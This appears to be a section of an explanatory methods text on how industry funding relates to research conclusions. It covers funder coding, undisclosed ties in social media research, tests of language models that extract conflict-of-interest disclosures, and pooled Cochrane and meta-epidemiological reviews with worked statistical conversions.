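Hiding the funder from coders takes work, and some teams don't do it. In *Conclusions in systematic reviews of mammography for breast cancer screening* (Raichand, Dunn and colleagues, 2017), two investigators read each review in full, which would normally include any disclosure statement. An easier option is to finish coding the conclusions before anyone looks up the funders, as the antidepressant team did.

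### Missing, mixed and indirect funding

Only 54% of the beverage articles named a sponsor, and only 19% of the scientific reviews among them did. Haslam and colleagues found no statement about study funding in 35% of the oncology meta-analyses. Of the infant-formula trials, 24% did not report a funder.

Some teams count papers that disclose no funder as independent of industry. Of the 23 reviews that Mandrioli and colleagues classed as not industry-sponsored, 13 disclosed no funder. Because industry might have paid for some of these 13, they ran a second analysis without them. If industry did pay for some, including them in the comparison group makes the two groups more alike and the ratio too small.

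The evidence is mixed on how papers that don't report funding or financial interests compare with those that do. In the drug trials studied by Als-Nielsen and colleagues, those with no reported funding fell between the nonprofit and for-profit groups. Raichand and colleagues found the same pattern for authors' financial interests in mammography. Conclusions favored screening in 75% of cases with a declared interest, 47% with no statement and 31% with an explicit denial. Among infant-formula trials, 10 of the 16 with no stated funding (63%) had positive conclusions, almost the same share as for trials with other funding. *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* reports more positive main findings in papers without a stated funder than in either academic-funded or industry-funded ones, so undisclosed company funding cannot fully explain the positive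 findings in that group.

How coders group papers with no statement of interests can change the result considerably. For women aged 50 to 69, mammography conclusions were favorable in 4 of 4 cases with declared interests, 4 of 6 with no statement and 2 of 10 with an explicit denial. Raichand and colleagues combined the cases with no statement and those with declared interests, which gives favorable rates of 80% against 20%, a risk ratio of 4. Combining them with the denials instead would give 100% against 38%, a ratio of 2.7. It is safer to keep papers with no statement as a separate group and report the ratio both ways.

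Mixed funding causes a similar problem. Among the BMJ trials that Kjaergard and Als-Nielsen studied, those with both for-profit and nonprofit funding scored 0.30 points lower than those with only for-profit funding, and did not differ significantly from trials without competing interests. Merging them with the for-profit trials would have reduced the gap between that group and trials without competing interests. Lesser's team excluded articles with mixed or unreported funding, which left only 76 of the 206 articles for the main comparison.

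*Reporting of financial conflicts of interest in meta-analyses of drug trials* used detailed rules to code funding. Coders treated a paper as industry-funded if industry paid "in part" and the paper named no other source, or if the money came from a nonprofit that drug companies fully sponsored. They also counted a company as a funder if it supplied only staff or statistical help.

Ignoring which product the funder sells can reverse the result. Mandrioli and colleagues found favorable conclusions in all four reviews funded by sweetener makers, in none of the four funded by rival industries such as sugar, and in 15 of the other 23. Comparing the sweetener makers' reviews with those 23 gives a risk ratio of 1.5. If a coder grouped all eight industry-funded reviews together, half would be favorable and the ratio would be 0.8, so industry funding would appear to make favorable conclusions less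 likely.

A study can have independent funding while its authors receive company money for other work. Haslam and colleagues coded study funding and authors' ties separately, counting only companies that could benefit from the findings. Conclusions were favorable in 7 of 9 meta-analyses with company funding, 17 of 21 in which only the authors had company ties, and 30 of 63 with neither. If both kinds of tie count as sponsorship, 80% of sponsored meta-analyses had favorable conclusions, against 48% of the rest, a risk ratio of 1.7. If the 21 with only author ties are grouped with the independent ones instead, the rates are 78% and 56%, a ratio of 1.4.

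### Hidden ties in social media research

This coding relies mostly on what authors choose to disclose. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) measured how much authors leave out. They collected 295 papers on social media, by 1,210 authors, from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They then searched public data for each author's funding, employment and collaboration ties to four companies that own social media platforms (Meta, X, Google and Microsoft). The data included a large index of scholarly papers and the companies' announcements of grants and fellowships. They checked the funding and employment ties by hand against other sources.

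A paper had a disclosable tie if at least one author had such a link within the period covered by the journal's rules (three years for *Nature*, four for *PNAS* and five for *Science*). Of the papers, 49% had disclosable ties (43% to 55%), but a reader could identify a tie from the paper itself, including its affiliations, acknowledgments and funding statement, in only 20% (15% to 25%). Of the 227 papers that explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had a disclosable tie.

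The definition of a tie is broad. Past collaboration was the most common kind, and a paper would count if one author had recently written with a Google employee, a link some readers will think too weak to matter. But the search also missed many ties. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared public records with the CVs of journal editors, they found that only 14% (5% to 25%) of the years in which an editor had company funding were visible in the public data. The search also largely could not detect gifts, consulting and stock ownership. The true share of papers with financial ties could therefore be well above what public records show.

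The ties were concentrated among prominent researchers. Only 21% of authors had a tie, and the top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the years of company support and collaboration. Authors with six or more papers in the sample almost always had one. An editor with a recent tie handled 35% of the papers that had academic editors, and about 30% of the reviewers who gave their names had ties. None of the published papers mentioned these ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that only one paper in five was free of ties among its authors, editors and reviewers, assuming that anonymous reviewers resemble the few who gave their names.

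These figures allow a rough calculation of how far nondisclosure would weaken a sponsorship comparison. Suppose a team coded funders from the papers alone. Out of every 100 papers, 20 would go into the industry group and 80 into the independent group. But 49 have ties, so 29 of the 80 apparently independent papers, or 36%, are in the wrong group. If papers with hidden ties are favorable as often as papers with open ones, the independent group's rate is a blend:

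apparent independent rate = 0.36 × tied rate + 0.64 × truly independent rate

The measured difference is then 64% of the true one. If 80% of sponsored papers and 60% of independent papers were favorable, the apparently independent papers would be favorable about 67% of the time. The gap would shrink from 20 points to 13, and the risk ratio from 1.33 to 1.19. If coders also classified only 90% of conclusions correctly, the gap would fall to about 10 points, half its true size, and the risk ratio to 1.16.

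Hidden ties may have more or less influence than disclosed ones. The loss would be smaller if most are old collaborations with little influence, and larger if authors tend to hide the ties that matter most. The study cannot settle this because it did not code whether findings favored the platforms. It did find that papers about people sharing misinformation had more ties than average and papers about how platforms work had fewer. Companies may have influenced the choice of topic, or they may support researchers who already preferred such topics.

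Other teams cannot easily check the coding because Bak-Coleman and colleagues withheld the dataset to protect the people in it. AI safety research could well have similar gaps in disclosure, since Meta, Google and Microsoft also build AI models and X has close ties to the AI developer xAI.

Mandrioli and colleagues also searched CVs, other articles and public databases of interests, and found undisclosed conflicts in 13 of the 31 sweetener reviews. Such searches improve the coding but take far longer than reading a funding statement.

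### Language models as coders

Language models could make the work much faster. In the most extensive test, *A large language model-based tool for identifying relationships to industry in research* (DeBono, Amar and colleagues, 2025) applied a tool called InfluenceMapper to 2,046 studies of whether benzene, cobalt and the sweetener aspartame cause cancer. An ordinary text extractor first pulls out each paper's funding statement, disclosures and acknowledgments. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, trained further on 7,861 labeled biomedical papers, then lists every organization in that text and classifies its relationship to the study and to each author.

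Two researchers checked every tie to industry that the tool reported. Their measure was positive predictive value, the share of reported ties that are real:

| Relationship | Benzene | Cobalt | Aspartame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry funded the study | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Industry gave an author a research grant | 83% | 59% | 54% |

The tool was almost always right when it reported that a company had funded a study. But for cobalt and aspartame, over 40% of the author grants it reported were mistakes, so a team would need to check those grants by hand.

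DeBono and colleagues did not measure how many disclosed ties the tool missed, and a tool can have a perfect positive predictive value while missing half of them. The extractor failed completely on 15% of the papers, which people then processed by hand, and it lost the affiliations of about half the authors. People also had to decide which organizations counted as industry, because the models they tried did poorly with names such as the Benzene Health Research Consortium. Another 1,492 organizations had an uncertain link to industry or were impossible to identify. The researchers did not code the studies' conclusions, which a sponsorship comparison also needs.

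Gaur, Balalau and colleagues (2025), in *The Search for Conflicts of Interest*, did measure how many ties a model missed, using 282 disclosure statements that people had already labeled. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, found 85% of the labeled relationships, and 76% of those it reported were correct. Models have improved a lot since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, so a team starting now could probably do better than either study. The Examination describes a similar approach for research on energy drinks, in which journalists used a language model to match authors with companies and compared its output with conflicts they had tagged by hand.

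Reading papers more carefully will not reveal ties they don't disclose. A model that extracted every tie from the text of the social media papers would have found ties in only 20% of them, although 49% had ties. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found that models asked about conflicts of interest often based their answers on the paper's own statement that there were none. GPT-5 Nano also made the opposite mistake, sometimes listing university funding as a possible conflict. Models that can search the web might look for ties in CVs and grant announcements, as Bak-Coleman's team did, but they would need to be tested on cases where the ties are already known.

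None of these tests measures how accurately models code whether a conclusion favors the sponsor. To check this, a team could remove the funding details from each paper, have a model code the conclusion, and compare its codes with those of trained people on a random sample. The team should check errors separately for sponsored and other papers, since a model that was 90% accurate overall could still code conclusions too favorably in one group. Removing names may not fully hide the funder, because a model may recognize a well-known paper from its training data. In AI safety, the sponsor may also have built the model that does the coding, so comparing models from several companies would be sensible.

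## The pooled reviews of Bekelman, Lexchin and Cochrane

In 2003, two teams pooled comparisons of company-funded and other studies, and both found that company funding multiplied the odds of a favorable study by about four. Cochrane's later reviews reported a ratio of about 1.3. Most of the difference arises because the 2003 teams calculated odds ratios and Cochrane calculated risk ratios.

### The two reviews of 2003

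*Scope and impact of financial conflicts of interest in biomedical research*, by Bekelman, Li and Gross, surveys what researchers had measured about money and medical science. They searched MEDLINE, the main database of medical papers, for papers from January 1980 to October 2002. They also searched a citation index, reference lists, letters, editorials and books, and asked experts. Studies had to be in English and give original figures on financial relationships among companies, researchers and universities. They screened 1,664 references, read 144 articles in full and kept 37. One of the three authors extracted all the data.

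Eight of the 37 papers in Bekelman's review compared the outcomes of industry-sponsored research with those of other research. Together they covered 1,140 primary studies and gave a Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio of 3.60 (95% CI 2.63 to 4.91) for conclusions that favored industry. The remaining papers dealt with other matters, such as the share of researchers with industry ties (about a quarter).

Four months later, Lexchin, Bero and colleagues (2003) looked only at drug companies in *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*. They searched two medical databases, MEDLINE from 1966 and Embase from 1980, through the end of 2002. They accepted papers in any language, including letters and conference abstracts, that quantitatively compared company-funded research with other research. They kept 30 papers out of 3,351 titles. They could calculate odds ratios for 18 comparisons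 from 15 of these papers. Seven comparisons came from economic studies of drugs and 11 from clinical trials or meta-analyses. The pooled odds ratio was 4.05 (2.98 to 5.51).

The second review, Lexchin's, shares five papers with Bekelman's. Lexchin and colleagues printed the counts behind their comparisons, so the effect of this overlap can be checked. Pooling all 18 tables again by the Mantel-Haenszel method gives an odds ratio of about 4.1, close to the published figure. The five shared papers alone give about 3.9 and the other ten about 4.4, so both groups point in the same direction.

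### Cochrane's reviews of 2012 and 2017

Cochrane published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* in December 2012 and updated it in 2017. The reviewers included papers in any language that quantitatively compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. They pooled risk ratios separately for results and conclusions. For the 2012 edition, they searched MEDLINE from 1948 and Embase from 1980, both to September 2010, and included 48 papers. For the 2017 update, they extended the search to February 2015 and added 27 papers. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the 75 papers compare more than 8,000 trials.

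| Outcome | 2012: risk ratio (papers) | 2017: risk ratio (papers) | Certainty in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable results on effectiveness | 1.24, 1.14 to 1.35 (14) | 1.27, 1.17 to 1.37 (25) | Moderate |
| Favorable conclusions | 1.31, 1.20 to 1.44 (21) | 1.34, 1.19 to 1.51 (29) | Low |
| Favorable results on harms | 1.87, 1.54 to 2.27 (3) | 1.37, 0.64 to 2.93 (4) | Very low |
| Agreement between results and conclusions | 0.84, 0.70 to 1.01 (5) | 0.83, 0.70 to 0.98 (6) | No rating in the abstract |

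The paper counts for 2012 come from *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes* (Seehusen and Koren, 2013), a summary for family doctors. "Moderate" certainty means that the true ratio is probably near the estimate, and "low" means that it may be quite different. The ratio for conclusions has the lower rating even though it is based on more papers. Adding papers reduces chance error but doesn't correct weaknesses that the papers share.

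If 60% of independent studies are favorable, the 2017 Cochrane ratios imply that about 76% of industry-sponsored studies have favorable results and about 80% have favorable conclusions. These figures are close, so most of the gap in conclusions may already be present in the results, although the two ratios come from different sets of papers and their confidence intervals overlap heavily. In the meta-analyses of blood-pressure drugs that Yank and colleagues studied, by contrast, only the conclusions varied clearly with company ties.

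The agreement ratio somewhat supports the idea that sponsored authors also interpret their findings more generously. If results and conclusions matched in 90% of independent studies, a ratio of 0.83 would mean that they matched in 75% of sponsored ones. The upper end of the confidence interval fell from just above 1 in the earlier edition to just below 1 in the 2017 edition, so only the later estimate counts as statistically significant. The estimate hardly changed, however, so the 2017 figure is barely stronger evidence than the earlier one.

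For harms, a favorable result is one that makes the product look safe. The 2012 ratio of 1.87 came from three papers covering 561 studies, and its interval was narrow. The later edition pooled four papers, and its interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93. More data cannot widen an interval in a fixed-effect analysis, so the wide interval almost certainly reflects a random-effects model and sharp disagreement among the papers. If the original three stayed in the pool and all four had about equal weight, the new paper's risk ratio would have to be near 0.5, meaning that sponsored studies were about half as likely as other studies to make the product look safe.

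The Cochrane abstract describes the harms results as "similar" in sponsored and other studies, which is too reassuring because the confidence interval is wide. Favorable safety findings could be anywhere from a third less common with industry sponsorship to nearly three times as common.

The reviewers could not pool the sizes of the treatment effects because papers reported them too differently. Of the ten papers on effect size in the 2012 edition, five found larger effects in industry-sponsored studies and five found no difference. By 2017 there were 19 such papers, and they still disagreed. Industry-sponsored studies can produce favorable results more often without finding larger effects. For example, if a company enrolls more patients, its trials will reach statistical significance more often with the same drug.

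One of the 2012 analyses compared trials sponsored by the test drug's maker with trials sponsored by the comparator's maker. Seehusen and Koren report that three papers, covering 151 drug studies, made this distinction. In two of these papers, results favored the test drug 4.64 times as often (2.08 to 10.32) when its own maker sponsored the trial. Conclusions favored it 5.90 times as often (2.79 to 12.49).

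These ratios are much larger than 1.3 partly because rival companies, which have their own reasons to dislike the test drug, funded the comparison studies. A ratio of 5.90 is possible only if rival companies' studies favored that drug no more than 17% of the time. Companies paid for both groups of studies, so the difference is hard to explain by industry research being generally larger or better run. It could still reflect real differences between drugs if each company chose to challenge products it expected to beat. The studies are also few, and the confidence intervals are wide.

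In August 2026, Cochrane's page for the review still showed the 2017 version. The pooled estimates therefore don't include any sponsorship comparisons published after early 2015, such as the 2026 study of hand surgery trials.

### Converting 3.60 into a risk ratio

An odds ratio does not correspond to any single risk ratio. The conversion depends on the base rate, here the share of independent studies that are favorable. If the base rate is p, then

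risk ratio = odds ratio ÷ (1 − p + p × odds ratio).

Take a base rate of 60%. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Multiplying by 3.60 gives odds of 5.4, which means that 5.4 out of every 6.4 sponsored studies are favorable, or 84%. Dividing 84% by 60% gives a risk ratio of 1.41. The same odds ratio gives very different answers at other base rates:

| Favorable among independent studies | Favorable among sponsored studies | Risk ratio |
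|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29% | 2.86 |
| 30% | 61% | 2.02 |
| 60% | 84% | 1.41 |
| 80% | 94% | 1.17 |

If 60% of independent studies were favorable, the interval around Bekelman's odds ratio converts to risk ratios of 1.33 to 1.47, entirely inside Cochrane's 2017 interval for conclusions, 1.19 to 1.51. If 30% were favorable, it converts to 1.77 to 2.26, entirely above Cochrane's. Whether the reviews agree therefore depends on how often independent studies were favorable in the papers that the 2003 teams pooled.

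Across the 18 comparisons in Lexchin and colleagues' review, outcomes were favorable in 472 of 563 company-funded studies (84%) and 443 of 750 independent ones (59%), a risk ratio of 1.42. Adding the counts together ignores differences between fields, but pooling the comparisons as risk ratios, again by the Mantel-Haenszel method, gives nearly the same result, 1.43, with an interval from 1.32 to 1.55. The clinical trials and meta-analyses alone give 1.38. The data behind the odds ratio of 4.05 therefore also give a risk ratio of about 1.4, slightly above Cochrane's 1.34.

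There may have been a real decline between the two periods, since journals and registries tightened their rules in the meantime, but the intervals overlap too much for the figures to show one.

A few of the individual comparisons show how far the two measures can diverge. The ratios here follow from the printed counts.

| Studies, and what counted as favorable | Company-funded | Other | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
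|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trials in journals and symposium issues: favorable outcome | 39 of 40 | 89 of 112 | 1.23 | 10.1 |
| Cost-effectiveness studies: support for extra spending | 9 of 10 | 15 of 34 | 2.04 | 11.4 |
| Drug trials in five major journals, 1992–94: positive outcome | 181 of 209 | 62 of 96 | 1.34 | 3.5 |
| Trials in five general journals, 1999–2000: support for the new product | 30 of 44 | 15 of 28 | 1.27 | 1.9 |

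The first two rows have nearly the same odds ratio. In the first row, independent trials were already favorable 79% of the time, so company funding could not raise that rate much. In the second, company-funded studies were twice as likely as independent ones to be favorable. A reader who saw only the odds ratios would think the two fields were equally affected.

The base rate can also be very low. It was 16% in Als-Nielsen and colleagues' drug trials, so applying Cochrane's risk ratio of 1.34 would predict favorable conclusions in 21% of company-funded trials. The actual rate was 51%. A pooled risk ratio transfers between fields no better than a pooled odds ratio, and applying either one requires knowing the base rate.

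### Whether weaker methods explain the gap

Lexchin and colleagues found 13 papers that compared the quality of methods by funder. None reported lower quality in company-funded research, which suggests that poor methods do not explain its favorable findings. Nine of the papers tested the difference statistically, and four of those found that the company-funded studies scored better.

Cochrane's 2017 reviewers found no difference between industry-sponsored and other studies in how they generated the random sequence, concealed the allocation from staff, kept track of patients or reported all their planned outcomes. Industry-sponsored studies were more likely to have satisfactory blinding, meaning that patients or researchers did not know who was receiving which treatment (risk ratio 1.25, confidence interval 1.05 to 1.50, 13 papers). Good blinding generally makes it harder for hopes about a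 drug to influence the measurements, so judging by blinding alone, industry trials should have been slightly less prone to exaggerated benefits.

These figures support the reviewers' view that standard quality checks cannot explain the gap. If sponsored studies match or exceed the others on a quality measure, that measure can hardly explain a gap in the sponsor's favor. But besides the choice of comparator, the checks also miss some unreported outcomes, because coders cannot always tell from a published paper what was left out.

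### How well the pooling holds up

A pooled estimate treats each comparison as separate evidence, but the comparisons may share trials. Two teams that survey arthritis trials will often include some of the same ones. Those trials then count twice, which makes the confidence interval around the pooled ratio too narrow. The ratio itself may change little unless the repeated trials are unusual.

Lexchin's review counted some studies twice. Three of its 15 papers supplied two comparisons each. One of these papers split its studies between general and specialist journals, which caused no double counting. The other two each used the same studies in both comparisons, under different definitions of a favorable outcome. One set contained 44 economic studies of cancer drugs, and the other 12 studies of drugs to prevent a respiratory virus. Counting each set only once gives an odds ratio between 3.9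 and 4.1, depending on which definition is used. Lexchin and colleagues also noticed that two papers on contraceptive pills shared seven studies, but only one of these papers supplied counts they could pool. They could not rule out further overlap because some papers did not fully list the studies they covered.

Overlap could be a larger problem for Cochrane, which pooled more papers from a longer period. In the worst plausible case, if every primary study appeared in two of the 29 papers on conclusions, the standard error would be too small by a factor of about 1.4, the square root of two. Correcting it would widen the interval from 1.19–1.51 to about 1.13–1.59, and chance would still be a poor explanation for the association.

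Differing definitions of "favorable" have a bigger effect than overlap. In the 44 economic studies of cancer drugs, 19 of the 20 company-funded studies had favorable conclusions, compared with 15 of the other 24, an odds ratio of 11.4. When the same studies were judged by a second definition, overstating the numerical results, the counts were 6 of 20 and 3 of 24, an odds ratio of 3.0. Lexchin's pool also includes a comparison in which "favorable" meant finding no increased risk of blood clots from newer contraceptive pills.

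The definition of a sponsored study varied as well. Eleven of the 30 papers in Lexchin's review reported that industry had funded some of the research but did not define funding. Others counted a study as company-funded if the company had supplied the drug or employed an author. The pooled odds ratio of 4.05 is hard to interpret because it combines several kinds of favorable outcome and several kinds of industry tie.

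The pooled studies are so varied that the true odds ratio probably differs between fields. Lexchin and colleagues tested for this and found no significant variation (P = 0.17), which corresponds to an I² of roughly 24% for 18 comparisons. But most of the comparisons used small tables, and such a test often misses real variation when each estimate is imprecise.

Cochrane's intervals suggest much more variation. The 2012 estimate for conclusions covered 3,941 studies. If they were split evenly by sponsor, with favorable rates near 80% and 60%, the log risk ratio would have a standard error of about 0.022 from chance alone. The published interval implies a standard error of 0.047, more than twice as large. The 2017 interval is even wider, even though it covers eight more papers. The most likely reason is that the reviewers' model allowed for real differences between fields, and the added papers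 increased those differences.

From these figures one can roughly estimate a prediction interval for a new field. This requires the simplifying assumption that all 21 papers in the 2012 analysis were the same size. Multiplying both standard errors by the square root of 21 gives the spread that each paper would have:

- Spread from chance alone: 0.022 × 4.58, or about 0.10
- Total spread: 0.047 × 4.58, or about 0.21
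- Spread from real differences: √(0.21² − 0.10²), or about 0.19

This corresponds to an I² of nearly 80%, which is considerable heterogeneity by the Cochrane handbook's standards. The prediction interval runs from about 0.9 to 2.0. The average ratio of 1.31 is well established for the fields the reviewers pooled, but in a new field company funding might make no difference to conclusions or might double the share that are favorable. These figures are rough, because papers of unequal size would change them somewhat. Even so, the range for a single new field must be far wider than the published interval around the average.

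Selective publication can affect sponsorship comparisons just as it affects drug trials. A striking difference between sponsors is an obvious subject for a paper, but a team that finds no difference may leave the result in a thesis or mention it in one line of an unrelated article that no database search will find.

Lexchin and colleagues found only 13 of their 30 papers through the two databases. The rest came from their own files, experts or reference lists, so the researchers may have known mainly of papers with dramatic findings. The nine comparisons from papers found in the databases give an odds ratio of about 3.9, and the nine from other routes give about 4.8. The odds ratio is 3.8 for the five comparisons that covered more than 100 studies and 4.7 for the 13 smaller ones. Selective publication would produce both patterns, because small comparisons with dull results are the easiest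 to leave unpublished. But differences of this size could easily be due to chance, and the larger comparisons and those found in the databases still show a large difference by sponsor.

Unpublished comparisons could plausibly account for a good part of the average gap in Cochrane's 2017 analysis, which pooled 29 comparisons and reported a risk ratio of 1.34 for favorable conclusions. If ten unpublished comparisons each had a risk ratio of exactly 1, and all comparisons had equal weight, adding them would lower the pooled ratio to 1.24. Adding 29 would lower it to 1.16. To remove the gap altogether, the unpublished comparisons would need to be very numerous or to show that sponsored studies were less favorable.

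The reviewers also had a stake in the question. Lexchin and Bero worked on the 2003 review and both Cochrane editions, and the 2017 update's five authors had all written earlier reviews or some of the papers it included. Such overlap is common in a small specialty, and two people independently extracted the data for each Cochrane edition. Still, the reviews share authors as well as evidence, so their agreement is less convincing than agreement among separate teams would be.

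### Systematic reviews, guidelines and opinion pieces

Cochrane has since applied the method to systematic reviews, which summarize research for doctors. *Financial conflicts of interests and results, conclusions, and quality of systematic reviews* (Hansen, Lundh and colleagues, 2019) compared reviews with and without financial conflicts of interest. A conflict could be company funding for the review or an author's ties to a company, so the exposed group is broader than in the reviews of sponsored trials. Hansen and colleagues found ten studies published up to November 2016, which together covered 1,010 systematic reviews, nearly all about drugs.

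Reviews with conflicts of interest were about twice as likely as other reviews to have favorable conclusions (risk ratio 1.98, confidence interval 1.26 to 3.11, from seven studies of 411 reviews). The main weakness is confounding, because other differences between the two groups could produce the gap. Hansen and colleagues judged eight of the ten studies to be at high risk of bias, mostly for this reason. But two studies matched each conflicted review with a similar review that had no conflicts, and they found a similar gap in conclusions. This makes it less likely that the gap exists only because conflicted authors review different drugs.

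There is much less evidence on results. The risk ratio for statistically favorable results was 0.84 (0.62 to 1.14), based on a single study of 124 reviews, which appears to be Yank and colleagues' study of blood-pressure drugs. Another study, of 14 matched reviews, found no significant difference in the estimated treatment effects (P = 0.64). This is too little evidence to show that conflicts of interest don't affect the results of systematic reviews.

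Systematic reviews with conflicts of interest tended to have weaker methods, unlike sponsored trials. Across 11 aspects of quality, the risk ratios for lower quality ranged from 1.00 to 1.83. Poor methods could therefore partly explain the favorable conclusions of these reviews, although they do not seem to explain those of trials. This difference may arise because regulators examine how a company ran its drug trial but do not have to approve review articles.

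The other extension covers documents in which experts give advice, and its authors were Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020). For Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports*, they searched up to February 2020 and included 21 studies. They planned to analyze four kinds of document separately:

| Document | Studies (documents) | Risk ratio for a favorable recommendation | 95% confidence interval |
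|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 4 (86) | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 4 (629) | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Opinion pieces | 4 (284) | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| Narrative reviews | 4 (457) | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |

Advisory committees advise regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration on whether to approve a drug. A narrative review summarizes a subject without systematically searching for and selecting studies, as a formal review does.

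Every interval includes 1, so none of the four analyses rules out chance. But all four estimates are above 1, and combining them gives 1.26 (1.09 to 1.44). The estimate for guidelines alone is also 1.26. The reviewers decided to combine the analyses only after seeing the data, and doing so assumes that editorials and committee votes are similar enough to average.

The estimate of 2.62 for opinion pieces is the least precise of the four and would get only about 1% of the weight in a simple precision-weighted average. Conflicts of interest could plausibly matter more in editorials, where authors have the most freedom, but the data are equally compatible with an effect no larger than in guidelines.

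Confounding is a problem here too. Fifteen of the 21 studies compared documents that may have differed in other ways, for instance by covering different drugs for different patients. Companies also seek out specialists who already think well of their products and would probably recommend them without being paid.

Beliefs and professional interests may affect recommendations about as much as money does. Nejstgaard and colleagues found one study of 12 breast cancer guidelines, in which those with a radiologist as an author were 2.10 times as likely to recommend routine screening. With so few guidelines, the confidence interval was wide, from 0.92 to 4.77.

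## Comparing trials of the same treatment under different funders

Company-funded trials could have favorable results more often than other trials even if every trial's numbers were correct, because companies may test different products in different ways. Researchers can remove much of this difference by comparing only trials of the same treatment. The average gap in measured effects is then only a few percent, and chance could explain it. But a study of psychiatric drugs that made a similar comparison found a large gap, much of which probably came from unpublished trials.

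### Rival explanations for the gap

Companies may test more promising products and choose weaker comparators than other funders do. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) found both patterns in trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics.

A company can also choose an outcome that its product easily improves. *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials* (Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado, 2017) examined 509 trials from three leading medical journals and separated clinical endpoints, such as death or stroke, from surrogate endpoints, such as laboratory tests and scans. In drug trials with surrogate endpoints, the new treatment multiplied the odds of a good outcome by 4.10 with for-profit funding and by 1.66 with nonprofit funding. In drug trials with clinical endpoints, the effects did not differ by funder.

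Across all 509 trials, for-profit funders used surrogates only slightly more often than nonprofit ones (26% versus 20%), so the gap has more to do with the size of the measured effects than with how often companies used surrogates. Companies may pick the surrogates that their drugs change most. *Industry Funding by Itself is Not a Reason for Rating Down Studies* (Lima, Agarwal and Guyatt, 2024) discusses a later survey of three major journals, in which industry-funded trials used surrogates and placebo comparators more often than other trials.

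*Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*, the 2003 review, reports that company-funded research was less likely to be published than other research. However, companies now seem to be better than other sponsors at posting results in public registries. Among trials approved in 2012, companies had posted results for 150 of 179 (84%), while sponsors outside industry had done so for 23 of 147 (16%), according to *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols.

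Finally, authors may describe an ordinary result generously. Some of these explanations count as bias and others as confounding.

| Explanation | Bias or confounding | Would it still affect a comparison of trials of the same treatment? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies test more promising products | Confounding | No |
| Companies choose weaker comparators or easier endpoints | Depends on the question | Not if the trials share a comparator and an endpoint |
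| Companies leave unfavorable trials unpublished | Bias in the published evidence as a whole | Yes, unless reviewers find the missing trials |
| Authors word conclusions generously | Bias in the conclusions | No, because the comparison uses only the numbers |
| Someone distorts the data or the analysis | Bias in the trial | Yes |

It is hard to classify the choice of comparator as either a confounder or a source of bias. If a company tests a new painkiller against too low a dose of an old one, the trial may still measure the difference between those two treatments perfectly. Someone studying whether company money distorts measurements should therefore treat the comparator as a confounder and hold it constant. But a doctor choosing between the two painkillers would reasonably call the evidence biased, because the dose of the old drug was too low.

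### The ratio of odds ratios

A meta-epidemiological study starts from existing meta-analyses, each of which gathers trials that address one treatment question. Within each meta-analysis, researchers compare trials that have some feature, such as company funding, with trials that lack it.

The odds ratios in this design describe patients, whereas those in a sponsorship comparison describe studies. Take a meta-analysis of a drug meant to prevent heart attacks. An odds ratio below 1 means that patients on the drug had lower odds of a heart attack than patients in the comparison group. Suppose the company-funded trials give a combined odds ratio of 0.60 and the other trials give 0.67. Dividing one by the other gives the ratio of odds ratios, or ROR:

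ROR = 0.60 ÷ 0.67 = 0.90

A value below 1 means that company-funded trials show a larger benefit. If 30% of patients in the comparison group had heart attacks, the drug would prevent 9.5 heart attacks per 100 patients according to the company-funded trials and 7.7 according to the other trials.

Dividing one odds ratio by the other removes the advantage of a promising product. If the drug works very well, both odds ratios will be low, and their ratio can still be 1.

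The second step is to pool the logarithms of the RORs from many meta-analyses, weighting each by its precision. The standard error combines the uncertainty of both groups of trials. If the log odds ratios have standard errors of 0.12 and 0.09, for example, the log ROR has a standard error of √(0.12² + 0.09²), or 0.15. Here are three invented meta-analyses:

| Treatment | Company-funded trials | Other trials | ROR | Standard error of log ROR |
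|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart drug | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Antibiotic | 0.80 | 0.76 | 1.05 | 0.10 |
| Vaccine | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

The pooled ROR is 0.98, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.14. Two of the three ratios are well below 1, but the antibiotic's ratio gets 62% of the weight because it is the most precise.

Sterne and colleagues described this two-step method in 2002, and researchers have since used it to study many features of trials. *Intervention effect estimates in randomised controlled trials conducted in primary care*, for instance, uses it to compare trials in primary care with those in more specialized settings.

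A meta-analysis is useful for this comparison only if it contains trials with both kinds of funding, and the newest drugs often have trials funded only by their makers. In Oostrom's psychiatric data, no pair of drugs still without generic competitors had trials under different sponsorship. The method therefore provides little evidence about drugs during the years when their makers have the most to gain from good results.

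### What the pooled ratios show

The largest published synthesis, *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023), pooled eight meta-epidemiological studies covering 264 meta-analyses and 2,725 trials. The ROR was 0.95, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.06. If independent trials of a drug gave an odds ratio of 0.80, this interval implies that company-funded trials of the same drug would on average give one between 0.68 and 0.85. The data are therefore compatible with both no exaggeration and a moderate amount.

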